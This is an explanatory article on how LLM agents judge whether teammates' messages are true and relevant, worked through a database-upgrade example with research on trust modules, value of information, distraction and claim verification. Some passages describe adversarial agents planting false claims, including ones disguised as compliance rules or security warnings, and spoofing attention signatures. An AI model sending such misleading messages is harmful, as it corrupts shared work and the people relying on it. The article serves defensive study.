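# How AI agents judge whether messages from other agents are true and relevant to the task

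## What an agent must decide when a message arrives

A language-model agent is a program that pursues a goal by having a large language model choose each step and software tools carry it out. Developers often assign several agents to one job, and the agents coordinate by sending each other text messages. Some of these messages are false or irrelevant to the job. Each agent must therefore decide which ones to act on, since acting on all of them will eventually spoil the work and ignoring them all leaves little benefit from having teammates. People face the same problem when they rely on what others tell them, and researchers who study agents have borrowed from theories of how people handle it.

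### Agents, roles and channels

*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual working cycle. An agent receives a task in words. The language model breaks the task into parts and writes a plan, then produces structured text that names a tool, such as a web search or a database query. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result, which the model reads before it revises the plan and repeats the cycle. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only the information in its *context*, the text it reads before writing its next words. The context contains instructions, recent conversation, tool results and the model's own earlier reasoning.

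Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, use symbols to describe the cycle of belief, planning and action. The agent cannot observe the true state of the world directly, so it keeps a belief state *b*ₜ, its picture of the world at step *t*. It uses this belief state and the goal *g* to make a plan, *p*ₜ = Φ(*b*ₜ, *g*), and then uses the belief state and the plan to choose an action, *a*ₜ = E(*b*ₜ, *p*ₜ). It updates its beliefs with what it then observes and starts the next round from *b*ₜ₊₁. When agents work in a group, the cycle also includes a step in which each agent broadcasts a message to its neighbours. A teammate's message can change the receiver's *b*ₜ, and through it every later plan. A falsehood can therefore remain in the belief state for several rounds before any action visibly goes wrong.

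A developer turns single agents into a group by giving each one a role and deciding who may write to whom. The role fixes what an agent does, what it can observe and what it may decide. *Position* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines the messaging permissions as two lists for each agent, one of the agents it may receive messages from and one of the agents it may send them to. These permitted links are the group's channels. A message is anything one agent sends another that enters the receiver's context, whether a claim, a recommendation, a request or a result. Some groups also keep a shared memory, through which a message can reach agents the sender did not have in mind. The group also has a shared objective, which includes the outcome it has to achieve and the standard by which somebody will score its work.

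Suppose four agents must upgrade the database behind a booking site and keep the bookings working. The planner divides up the job, the researcher reads the vendor's documentation for the new version, the coder inspects and changes the database, and the tester runs trial bookings. Partway through, the researcher tells the coder that the new version drops the date type, so all date columns must be converted to plain text before the upgrade. The date type is the storage format that lets the database sort dates and count the days between them. The coder has not read the documentation and must decide whether to convert the columns.

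### The default is to accept

In most groups, nothing checks that message before the coder acts on it. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, write the receiving model's input as P = C | M, where C is the context so far (the agent's profile, its task instructions, earlier exchanges), M is the incoming message, and the bar means that the software appends M to C. The model reads the result as one text, so the researcher's sentence about dates appears alongside the planner's instructions and the output of the coder's own database queries.

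The 2026 position paper includes a check at this point in its formal description of a group. Part of that description is C = (S, M, T), where C now stands for communication, S is the structure of channels, M is the messages, and T is a trust management module that determines whether an agent should accept an incoming message into its working context. Ideally, T would let agents reject unclear or incoherent messages. But in most existing frameworks, He and colleagues write, agents act on what they receive without any verification.

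The position paper cites only two frameworks, CAMEL and AutoGen, which is weak evidence for a claim about "most". Both date from 2023, and developers have built and rebuilt many frameworks since. The 2025 paper on trust makes the stronger claim that agents "treat all incoming messages equally", but Pengfei He is the lead author of both papers, so the second adds little independent support to the first.

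Some systems verify that a message is authentic and intact, but not that it is true. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a design in which agents exchange messages through a blockchain, a shared record that resists tampering, and software checks each sender's signature against a registered key. The receiver goes ahead only if the named agent sent the message and nobody altered it on the way. These checks are useful, but they would also pass a genuine message from a researcher who has misread the release notes.

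The lack of a module doesn't prove that a model believes whatever it reads, since the model may resist a message without being prompted to. There is a hint of this in the 2025 paper, for which He and colleagues wrote or collected more than 20,000 messages, most of them faulty in exactly one respect. They examined attention, the weights that govern how much a model draws on each earlier word. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the faulty messages drew more attention than the sound ones. But when they asked GPT-4o to rate messages, its ratings separated good from bad much less clearly. He and colleagues read this as a mismatch between a model's internal processing and its output. The comparison doesn't fully support that reading, because the attention patterns they show and the ratings come from different models. It does suggest that "equally" is too strong, and that something odd about a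 message can affect a model's internal processing without changing its verdict.

### True, relevant, and from whom

The coder needs answers to three questions about the date message. Is it true? Does it matter to the upgrade? And how reliable is the researcher that sent it? People tend to run these together, since true, useful remarks from dependable colleagues are the ordinary case. For the first two questions, one message for each combination shows how they come apart:

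| | Relevant to the upgrade | Irrelevant to the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | The new version reserves the word "slot", so the column of that name needs another name. | The vendor released the new version on a Tuesday. |
| **False** | The new version drops the date type, so all date columns must first become text. | The vendor named the new version after a river. (It was a lake.) |

The date message is in the bottom row, assuming the vendor has kept the type. The coder cannot see the row labels.

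A message is relevant here to the degree that believing it should change what the receiver does for the shared objective. The story about the river is irrelevant because believing it does not affect how well an agent upgrades the database. A false message can still be highly relevant. Misinformation, meaning false content that looks plausible, whether or not its sender intends to deceive, becomes dangerous to a group when it is also relevant.

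The third question is about the sender. Its answer doesn't settle the other two, since even a careful researcher can misread a page. But what the coder knows about the researcher is still evidence, and sometimes the only evidence it has. The coder also has to allow for both misinformed senders, which pass on falsehoods they believe, and adversarial senders, which somebody has set up or altered to mislead other agents. The two can send identical messages.

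### Two models from human conversation

The best-known account of what speakers owe their hearers is *Logic and Conversation* (1975), by the British philosopher of language Paul Grice. He observed that conversation is usually cooperative, and that each contribution should be what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* sets out the more specific rules, or maxims, that he placed under this principle. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant". Under the maxim of quality, speakers should try to make their contribution true. Gunlogson, in *De-Maxim-izing Quality*, quotes its two parts: "Do not say what you believe to be false", and "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence".

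The second part is the useful one for agents. An adversarial researcher breaks the first rule when it reports a change it knows is imaginary, and a researcher that guesses from an old forum post breaks the second. But a misinformed sender can follow both rules. If the vendor's own page was wrong when the researcher read it, the researcher sent the coder a false report that it believed and had decent evidence for.

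Hearers who assume that a speaker is following the maxims also infer things the speaker hasn't said. In one of Grice's examples, someone says he is low on gas, and a second person replies that there is a station around the corner. The reply would be pointless if the station were closed, so the hearer infers that the second person has reason to think it is open. Similarly, the researcher has only made a claim about a product and drawn an instruction from it, but a coder that assumes the researcher is cooperative will also infer, perhaps wrongly, that the researcher has checked which version the group is installing.

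The paper on trust by He and colleagues turns Grice's ideas into six properties of a message that software can score: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, freedom from bias, clarity, and quality of language. Its definition of relevance is looser than the one above, because a message only has to address the question or the surrounding discussion without going off topic. The Tuesday release date would arguably pass that test, since it concerns the version the group is installing, even though learning it should not change what any agent does.

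Grice's maxims are rules for speakers, and a hearer cannot directly observe whether a speaker has kept them. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that people have a suite of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, whether accidental or intended. Vigilance is the ability to use good information from others and discard bad information. The paper describes it as the opposite of blind trust, but compatible with a great deal of trust. It compares vigilance to walking through a crowd, where people trust strangers not to barge into them but still pay some attention to everyone's path.

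On this account, a hearer is vigilant towards both the source of a message and its content. The hearer judges the speaker's competence (whether it knows the truth) and benevolence (whether it means to share what it knows), both of which can vary with the topic and the occasion. The hearer also checks whether the content fits with what the hearer already believes. Sperber and colleagues mention joint action as a situation in which speakers gain nothing by misleading, since a misled partner spoils the result for both. Agents with one shared objective seem to be in that situation, so competence would be the main worry unless one of them is adversarial.

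They also separate understanding from accepting. A hearer works out what a remark means by asking what would make it worth hearing if it were true, which requires tentative trust. The same remark also triggers vigilance, and the hearer accepts it only if they find no reason for doubt. Earlier experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues suggest instead that people believe a statement first and doubt it afterward. They showed people made-up vocabulary facts ("A Monishna is a star"), each followed by a signal that it was true or false, and distracted some of them during the signal. The distracted people later tended to remember false statements as true.

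Sperber and colleagues reply that nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so participants had no reason to put effort into judging the claim. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran similar experiments with statements whose falsity had consequences, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. This suggests that a receiving agent can save effort by first asking what would change if the message were true, and checking it only if something would.

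The analogy with people is limited, because a person can understand a remark without accepting it. An agent without a trust module has no separate mechanisms for understanding a message and accepting it. The message is in the context, where every later plan can draw on it, and any caution about using it has to come from the model itself.

In the preprint *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much reserve current models show, using a notion of vigilance taken directly from Sperber. *Under the Influence* (2026) also uses the term, applying it to agents that take advice. Basta and colleagues tested seven models on questions that each model answered consistently. When the model was right, a simulated user pushed for a wrong answer, and when it was wrong, the user pushed for the right one with the same kinds of pressure. A model that gives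 way in the first case makes a false acceptance, which means acting on a bad message, and a model that holds firm in the second makes a false rejection, which means discarding a good one.

Both rates are needed because either one alone can make a model look better than it is. If *H* is the share of good corrections a model accepts and *F* the share of bad ones, its ability to tell them apart is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a proportion to a z-score. A model that accepts 90% of good corrections and 80% of bad ones has a *d′* of about 0.4. One that accepts 50% and 10% takes fewer corrections overall but discriminates much better, with a *d′* of about 1.3. Of the seven models, only the two from the GPT-6 family discriminated well. When the user cited a source the model could not consult, five of the seven accepted corrections more readily and four became worse at discriminating.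 Instructing models to revise only on verifiable evidence mostly changed how readily they accepted corrections, and improved discrimination in only one.

In a second study, the models acted as customer-support agents that were allowed to change accounts only for verified users. Five models never broke the rule, including some that had readily dropped correct answers in the first study. So how easily a model gives way in conversation does not reliably predict what it will do with its tools. The pressure in both studies came from users, and a model may well respond differently to another agent on its team.

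### The coder's decision in numbers

Whether the coder should convert the columns depends on what each choice would do to the upgrade. Suppose the shared objective gives these scores, out of 100:

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Convert the date columns to text** | 80 | 20 |
| **Leave the columns alone** | 0 | 100 |

If the new version has dropped the date type, converting the columns lets the upgrade succeed with some loss of convenience, while leaving them alone makes it fail. If the type is still there, converting them needlessly and seriously impairs the booking system's handling of dates.

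Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true. Converting the columns then has an expected score of 80*p* + 20(1 − *p*), and leaving them alone has an expected score of 100(1 − *p*). Both scores are 50 at *p* = 0.5. The threshold is 0.5 because either mistake loses 80 points. A false acceptance scores 20 instead of 100, and a false rejection scores 0 instead of 80.

Vendors seldom remove something so basic, so before any message arrives the coder puts the probability of removal, its *prior*, at 0.2. On the prior alone, converting the columns is worth 32 and leaving them unchanged is worth 80, so leaving them unchanged is clearly better.

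Then the researcher's message comes in. How far it should move the coder depends on how often the researcher would send such a message in either case. Say that it makes this report 90% of the time when the claim is true, and 20% of the time when the claim is false, through misreading or out-of-date pages. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines these figures:

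P(true | report) = P(report | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(report | true) × P(true) + P(report | false) × P(false)]

= (0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 0.53

In 100 upgrades like this one, the claim would be true in 20, and the researcher would report it in 18 of those. It would be false in the other 80, and the researcher would still report it in 16. Only 18 of the 34 reports would therefore be correct. Treating the 90% as the probability that the claim is true ignores how rare such changes are.

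At 0.53 the coder should convert the columns, but only narrowly, because the expected scores are now about 52 for converting and 47 for leaving them alone. Each of the three questions supplies part of this calculation. The prior is what the coder knows about the claim, the two reporting rates are what it knows about the sender, and the scores establish relevance by determining whether a change in belief should change the action. Small errors in any of these would matter here. If the researcher raised this false alarm 25% of the time instead of 20%, the same message would bring the probability up to only 0.47, and the coder should leave the columns alone.

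## Relevance: whether a message should change a decision

People call a message relevant either because it is about the task or because it should change what an agent does. The researcher's report about the date columns was relevant in both senses, since it was about the upgrade and was just strong enough to change what the coder should do. Software that filters messages usually looks for shared subject matter, which is easy to compute, but a message improves the group's score only by changing what some agent does.

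### Same subject, different decision

Software usually measures shared subject matter by embedding similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The software computes one list for the coder's task and one for each message, then keeps the messages whose lists are closest to the task's. It can instead ask a language model to rate each message.

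Similarity can mislead in both directions. "The new manual has a long chapter on date columns" is on topic but doesn't change the decision. "The building loses power at two tonight" doesn't mention a database, yet a coder about to start a three-hour database upgrade at midnight should wait. A language model might rate the second message correctly, but models can also mistake shared words for relevance. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) compares models' labels for search results with those of human judges. The models' most common error was to accept a useless passage, often one that contained the words of the query. They could even label random words as relevant when the query was mixed in.

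Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured usefulness directly. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up passages and places them in a model's context before the model answers, so a passage reaches the model much as a teammate's message would. They defined the utility of a passage *d* for a model L and a question *q* as

*u*(*d*; L, *q*) = Acc(L(*q*, *d*)) − Acc(L(*q*, ∅))

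which is the model's accuracy with the passage minus its accuracy without it. On two of their datasets, only about half of the passages that human annotators had marked as the right evidence were useful to a given model by this test. Sometimes the model already knew the answer, and sometimes it failed to make use of the passage. On questions from Google users, the small model Qwen3-8B got 67% right with the human-marked passages and 79% with passages that had proved useful to that particular model. The second figure is a ceiling, because nobody can select those passages without knowing the answers. But it does show that relevance depends on the receiver. A true and important message is worth nothing to a coder that already knows it.

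### Calculating the value of a message

Decision theory has a general form of this comparison. Howard (1966), in *Information Value Theory*, valued information by what a decision maker gains from having it before choosing. For an agent, the value of listening to a sender is

*V* = Σₘ P(*m*) × maxₐ E[score | *a*, *m*] − maxₐ E[score | *a*]

Here *m* runs over everything the agent might hear, including silence, and *a* runs over the actions it can take. The first term is the expected score of an agent that hears *m* and then picks its best action. The second is the expected score of the best action chosen without listening.

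In the database example, the coder converts the columns if the researcher reports that the date type is gone, and otherwise leaves them alone. In 100 such upgrades, with the same prior and reporting rates as before, the outcomes are:

| | The researcher reports it | The researcher does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true (20)** | 18 upgrades, scoring 80 each | 2 upgrades, scoring 0 each |
| **The claim is false (80)** | 16 upgrades, scoring 20 each | 64 upgrades, scoring 100 each |

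The total is 8,160, or 81.6 per upgrade. A coder that ignores the researcher and always leaves the columns alone averages 80, so listening adds only 1.6 points per upgrade. The gain is small because the researcher's messages save 80 points on each of 18 upgrades but lose 80 on each of 16 others. A researcher that never erred would raise the average to 96.

Suppose the researcher raises a false alarm 40% of the time instead of 20%. It would send 32 false reports for every 18 true ones, so its message would raise the probability only to 0.36. That is below the threshold of 0.5, so the coder should leave the columns alone whatever it hears, and the value of listening is zero. A coder that acted on the report anyway would average 68.8, well below its score if it heard nothing. The message has the same wording in both cases, and a coder that fully believed it should still convert the columns,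 but how much the coder should believe it depends on the sender. Relevance in the sense of value therefore depends on reliability. In this example, listening has value only if the false-alarm rate is below 22.5%.

A message that has no value alone can have value when combined with another. If a second agent with the same poor record made the same report, and its errors were independent of the researcher's, the probability would rise to 0.56 and the coder should convert. Listening to both agents is worth about 2.7 points, but a filter that scores messages one at a time would discard both reports because each has no value alone. Zhang, Bi and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their measure, which evaluates each passage separately.

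Dan Sperber, the lead author of the paper on epistemic vigilance, and Deirdre Wilson gave a different account in *Relevance* (1986), which grew out of Grice's work. They held that a remark is more relevant the more it improves the hearer's beliefs, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. On this account, learning that the vendor named the new version after a lake would be slightly relevant because it corrects a belief, even though it doesn't help with the upgrade decision. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) makes a similar distinction for speakers, between improving a listener's beliefs and guiding their actions. It replaces the older signalling games, in which only one action earns a reward, with a game in which every action has some value and the speaker can give only partial information to guide the choice.

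Sperber and Wilson also account for processing effort, which the formula for *V* leaves out. Every message an agent reads takes computing time and can reduce its accuracy.

### High relevance is a reason to check

This measure of relevance doesn't depend on whether the message is true, so a false report and a true one from the same researcher get the same value. An adversarial sender would choose a falsehood because believing it would change what the coder does, and a filter that ranks messages by their effect if believed would put that falsehood near the top. Relevant falsehoods also cause most of the harm in groups of agents. A high relevance score is therefore a reason to check a message before acting on it.

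Filtering by subject has a similar problem even when nobody is trying to deceive. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave models a question with a passage that did not contain the answer, and told them to abstain if the answer was missing. They scored each passage by the probability that the model would answer anyway. The useless passages that the search software ranked highest were also the most distracting, and adding a second, more careful ranking step made the top few more distracting still. They explain that a useless passage ranks high only if the software mistakes it for a relevant one, and the model tends to make the same mistake.

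They then placed the most distracting passages next to one that contained the answer. Seven open models were 6 to 11 points less accurate than when they had the right passage alone. Of the passages written to distract the models, hedged wrong answers ("may have been built via ...") were the most distracting on average. This is a problem for agents because careful teammates also hedge.

### What irrelevant text does to current models

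If an agent updates its beliefs correctly and reading takes no resources, *V* is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the message. But *V* can be negative for language models.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, studied the effect inside five small open models. Their running example is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". They put another sentence in front of it and recorded the change in the logit of "Berlin", the raw score that a model gives to a candidate for the next word:

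| Text placed in front | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

In this example, a true remark about computers hurts the model's answer nearly as much as a false statement about Germany. The effect involves attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. The heads that locate the answer mostly ignored the irrelevant words, but "Berlin" still lost support. Other heads attended partly to the irrelevant sentence and contributed less to the right answer. When Kukreja and colleagues stopped about ten of those heads from attending to the added text, the models recovered an average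 of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks and kept most of the benefit of helpful context. Developers who can only reach a model through a company's interface can't edit its heads, so they have to keep the irrelevant message out of the context.

Larger models look much steadier, at least on average. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of gibberish before questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's accuracy moved by less than one point on each. But on the tenth of questions where the gibberish hurt most, GPT-5.5 lost between 4 and 12 points, depending on the benchmark, and Mistral Large 3 lost as much as 53. Gains on other questions offset these losses. These figures already allow for the fact that picking the worst tenth makes random variation look like a loss. A single answer that changed from right to wrong could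 harm an agent that acts at every step, even if its average accuracy held steady, because some actions are irreversible.

Gibberish is a mild test because it contains nothing a model could believe. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, used text that a model might take seriously. Adding a random document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average over 11 datasets by 9%, an unrelated chat history lowered it by about 20%, and text written to resemble the question without helping to answer it lowered it by 38%. These averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest scores. The plain average falls by about 29% in the last case. Giving models tools and letting them plan in several steps improved their results on clean inputs but worsened them on noisy ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and newer models may well lose less.

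The number of distractors that are easily confused with the right item may matter more than the amount of text. In a small retrieval test in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), a model found the right item in all 15 trials when all 50 distractors were easy to tell apart from it. It succeeded in 10 trials when one of the 50 was confusable, and in 5 when two were. Length also has some effect on its own. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy fell even when the added text was blank space, though it fell less for closed models such as GPT-4o than for small open ones.

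It is unclear whether more reasoning helps. In tests by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-4.1's loss on its worst tenth of questions from about 20 points to 6 on one benchmark. But Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer. The kind of text may explain the difference. A model that reasons can redo a calculation that gibberish disturbed, but it also has more chances to build on a plausible distractor. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) also reports that models reason for less time about a problem when it follows a long stretch of Shakespeare.

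Training aimed at the problem seems to help more. Lee and colleagues rewarded a small model for picking out the helpful information in its reasoning, as well as for correct answers. With random documents in the context, its average score rose from 36 to 56, but only to 38 when they rewarded correct answers alone. The gain was smaller for text that resembled the question, from 25 to 33.

### Learning when to speak and whom to hear

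Filtering messages is an older problem than language-model agents. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, small neural networks learn by trial and error to earn a reward together, and their messages are lists of numbers. An early system, CommNet, gave each agent the plain average of its teammates' internal states:

*c*ⱼ = (1 ÷ (J − 1)) × Σ *h*ᵢ, summed over all agents *i* other than *j*

With J agents, one useful message makes up only 1/(J − 1) of what the receiver gets. IC3Net, the system in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (2018), added a gate, a small network inside each agent that learned from reward alone whether to communicate at each step. In a competitive chase game, predators learned to stop communicating once they had reached the prey. The gate does not let agents choose whether to listen, which the paper leaves to future work.

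In *TarMAC* (2018), each sender attaches a signature to its message, and each receiver forms a query from its own situation. The better the signature matches the query, the more weight the receiver gives that message when adding the messages together. In one run, an agent looking for something blue began attending to a teammate just as the teammate passed a blue object. The message probably contained the object's coordinates, and the searching agent later reached the object. Training had shaped both signatures and queries to earn reward, so a match reflected what helped the task as well as similarity of subject. The benefit over weighting all messages equally grew as the tasks became harder.

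The sender writes the signature, however. In training, all agents shared the reward, so they had no reason to misuse the signature. An adversarial sender could attach a "blue" signature to false coordinates and get the receiver's full attention.

Later systems combined the two ideas. *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes one, G2ANet, that first decides whether two agents should communicate and then weights the remaining messages. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that scoring every pair of agents takes a lot of computation. *When to Communicate* (2026) criticizes IC3Net's gate as a black box with no explicit notion of uncertainty, and proposes a gate that depends on how far the agents' beliefs differ. This gate is easier to interpret, but agents can disagree about things that don't matter to the task.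 For example, two agents can disagree completely about the name of the new version without any effect on the upgrade.

### Cutting links between language-model agents

Developers of language-model groups more often filter by removing channels. They treat the group as a graph, with agents as nodes and channels as links, and look for links that the group can do without. *AgentDropout* (2025) takes its definition of redundancy from an earlier method, AgentPrune. Links are redundant if the group performs at least as well without them, that is, if *μ*(G′) ≥ *μ*(G), where *μ* measures the group's performance, G is the full graph and G′ is the graph with those links removed. This definition tests whether a whole channel, rather than a single message, is relevant to the decision.

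AgentPrune learns a weight for each link between agents and deletes the redundant links. Many groups perform about as well afterward, according to the survey *Graph-Augmented Large Language Model Agents* (2025). *Adaptive Graph Pruning for Multi-Agent Communication* (2025) chooses which agents and links to use for each task. *SafeSieve* (2025) starts with subject matter, using a language model to judge what the agents have to offer each other, then relies increasingly on their measured performance as evidence comes in. *SafeSieve* reports a loss of only 1.23% when some of the agents were malicious.

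Moderate pruning can reduce token use without lowering accuracy. In *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the best setting removed about a quarter of the links and a fifth of the agents. Token use fell by 25%, and average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 89.6% to 90.7%. Removing 40% of the agents saved 43% of the tokens, but average accuracy fell to 88.7%, mostly because of a 6.5-point drop on a programming benchmark. The paper suggests that programming depends on different roles to write and verify the code. The database group also divides its work this way.

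A pruning method has to estimate a link's value from past tasks, and a reliable estimate can require many of them. The link from the researcher to the coder is worth 1.6 points per upgrade on average, but in any single upgrade it gains 80 points, loses 80 or makes no difference. Over 100 upgrades, the standard error of the average gain would be about 4.7 points, so this useful link could easily look harmful. Distinguishing its value from zero with any confidence would take more than 3,000 upgrades.

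## Truth: checking a message against knowledge, evidence and records

The researcher's report would change what the coder does, so the coder has good reason to check it before touching the database. To check it thoroughly, the coder can split the message into separate claims and test each one against its model's built-in knowledge, what the other agents have written, evidence from a source or a trial run, and any record of where the claim came from. These tests catch different errors, and some take far more effort than others.

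### Splitting the message into claims

The researcher's message sounds like one claim, but converting the columns makes sense only if four things are true:

| Claim | Where the coder can check it |
|---|---|
| The version in the release notes has no date type. | The release notes, or a trial upgrade |
| The group is installing that version. | The planner's instructions |
| The upgrade will fail if any date columns remain. | A trial upgrade |
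| Converting those columns to text will prevent the failure. | A trial upgrade |

The earlier calculation assigned a probability to the first claim and assumed the others were true. Suppose the planner never named a version, so the coder is only 90% sure of the second claim, and every other version keeps the date type. The probability that the type will be missing then drops from 0.53 to 0.48, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the coder should leave the columns alone. Asking the planner for a version number takes very little effort and could change that decision.

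*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) applies this logic to an agent's claim that it has finished a task. A model splits the claim G into parts that are each necessary and together sufficient, so that

G ≡ G₁ ∧ G₂ ∧ … ∧ Gₘ

where ∧ means "and". For a software repair, "the task is done" might become "the reported bug is gone" and "the change introduced no new defects". FActScore, a method from 2023 that many later systems build on, instead counts the share of claims that a source supports. That suits an encyclopedia article better than an instruction. With three true claims out of four, the researcher's message would score 75%, and the coder could still ruin the date columns.

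Checking a message as a whole tends to hide false claims within it. According to *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), correct text around a false claim weakens the signal that something is wrong. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a model repeatedly failed to split statements with several parts and marked them as fully supported on partial evidence.

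Each claim split from a message has to make sense alone, since a checker that reads "it drops the date type" can't tell what "it" is. *DecMetrics* (2025) uses one step to fill in such context and another to set aside unverifiable text, such as hypothetical examples. The system in *Decomposed Entailment* copies claims word for word, because a model that paraphrases may silently correct an error it should be looking for. The splitting instructions in *VeriGraph* (2026) include removing hedges, which would turn "may drop the date type" into "drops the date type" and lose the researcher's doubt.

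Current models split text fairly well. *VetScore* (2026) describes a system that checks long answers to veterinary questions. A manual check of 120 passages found problems in 11, mostly slight changes of meaning or incomplete splits. Correcting them barely changed the system's scores.

But even when a message is split well, the verdicts can be wrong. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that the gains from splitting vary with the length of the text and the strength of the checking model. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helped when each part had its own evidence and the verdicts on the parts were reliable. When the evidence was coarse or the verdicts were unreliable, splitting could make no difference or do harm. Errors on the parts also accumulate. A checker that wrongly rejects 7% of true claims would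 reject at least one claim in about 25% of messages that contain four true claims, if its errors were independent.

### What the model already knows

The coder can test a claim using only the knowledge in its own model. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on nine datasets, using three small open models. In most of the methods, the model saw only a claim, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris". The paper scored each method by the chance that it would rank a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one. Guessing would score 50%.

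Asking a small model to rate each claim scored 72% on average. INTRA, the best method without search, scored 73%. It combines the outputs of small classifiers applied to the activity in the model's middle layers. Giving the model five search results with each claim raised the score for ratings to 77.5%. GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025, scored 84% without search, so model size mattered more than search. Newer models probably do better, but a checker that scores 84% would still rate a false claim above a true one in about one pair out of six.

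This test works best on stable, widely published facts and less well on exact figures. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) describes a model that often came close to the right figure but had not memorized most of the specific facts precisely. If the researcher said that a booking table could hold only ten rows, a model would probably detect the error, but it would be much less likely to detect a limit that was wrong by 10%.

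The model also has no information from after its training. If the vendor released the new version last week, the coder can draw only on the model's general knowledge that databases almost always have a date type. The prior of 0.2 already reflects that knowledge, so the coder should not check the claim's plausibility with its model and then lower the probability again, which would count the same evidence twice. A coder that relied on this test alone would also reject true messages whenever the news was surprising, and groups often need a researcher to find surprising news.

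### What the other agents have written

Suppose the tester has reported that it sorted trial bookings by date on the new version. That conflicts with the researcher's report, so the coder knows that at least one of them is wrong and that it should look further. But the conflict doesn't show which report to doubt. Comparing reports also won't reveal an error that no other agent has had reason to mention.

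*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. A faithfulness error is a claim that contradicts the evidence the agent had or isn't supported by it. A factuality error is a claim that contradicts the facts, or whatever reference the task treats as the truth. If the researcher writes "according to the release notes" and the notes don't support the claim, the coder can discover this by reading them. But if the notes themselves are wrong, the researcher may have reported them faithfully and still made a false claim, which only a test of the software would reveal.

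Agreement between agents can mislead more than conflict. Suppose a second agent, with the same reporting rates as the researcher, also reports that the date type is gone. If its errors are independent of the researcher's, the probability that the type is gone rises from 0.53 to about 0.84. If it has only repeated the researcher's message, the probability should stay at 0.53. An independent report and a repeated one can look identical in the coder's context. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this can spread a falsehood through a whole group, as agents take each other's outputs as premises, store them and reuse them. It recommends tracking the origin of each claim, so that a receiver can tell two observations from one that was repeated.

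### Reading the source and running a trial

The coder can open the release notes, which should show whether the researcher misread or invented something, but not whether the vendor made an error. The coder also has to find the right passage, and *Fact in Fragments* (2025) points out that surface similarity can mislead a search for evidence too. A search for "date type removed" might well return the notes for a different version, or a page about a date function the vendor has dropped. *VeriGraph* therefore has a model judge separately whether the evidence is about the claim and whether it is enough to support it.

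A trial upgrade on a copy of the database gives stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's description. Suppose the trial fails at the date columns 95% of the time when the type is gone, and 5% of the time when it isn't, because of faults in the set-up. A failure then raises the probability that the type is gone from 0.53 to about 0.96, and a clean run lowers it to about 0.06. Either result would let the coder decide clearly, which the researcher's message could not do.

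A trial tests only the code it runs, so sorting by date might work while a monthly report that nobody ran is broken. A failure also doesn't by itself show what caused it, so a coder that sees an error near the date columns still has to read the error message.

The same approach works outside software. In *Gamma* (2026), agents guide a robot and write claims about what it has done, and a verifier compares each claim with recent camera images. The verifier can admit, correct, defer or reject a claim. In one case, an agent claimed that the robot had finished pressing a button, but the button was still visible in every frame. The verifier deferred the claim, so the claim did not affect the plan, and the robot tried again. Without the verifier, the agents sometimes recorded actions that they expected at that point but had no evidence for.

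### Claim checks in a working group

Xie and colleagues combined several of these tests to check messages between agents. GPT-4o-mini split each message into claims. The software used a small language model to compare these with claims the group had already confirmed, and sent doubtful ones to a verifier with a knowledge base. The software blocked false claims or rolled the group back to an earlier state.

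To test the system, they planted one false claim in groups built with three popular frameworks. Some versions stated the claim baldly, and others presented it as a compliance rule or a security warning. These are averages over the frameworks and versions:

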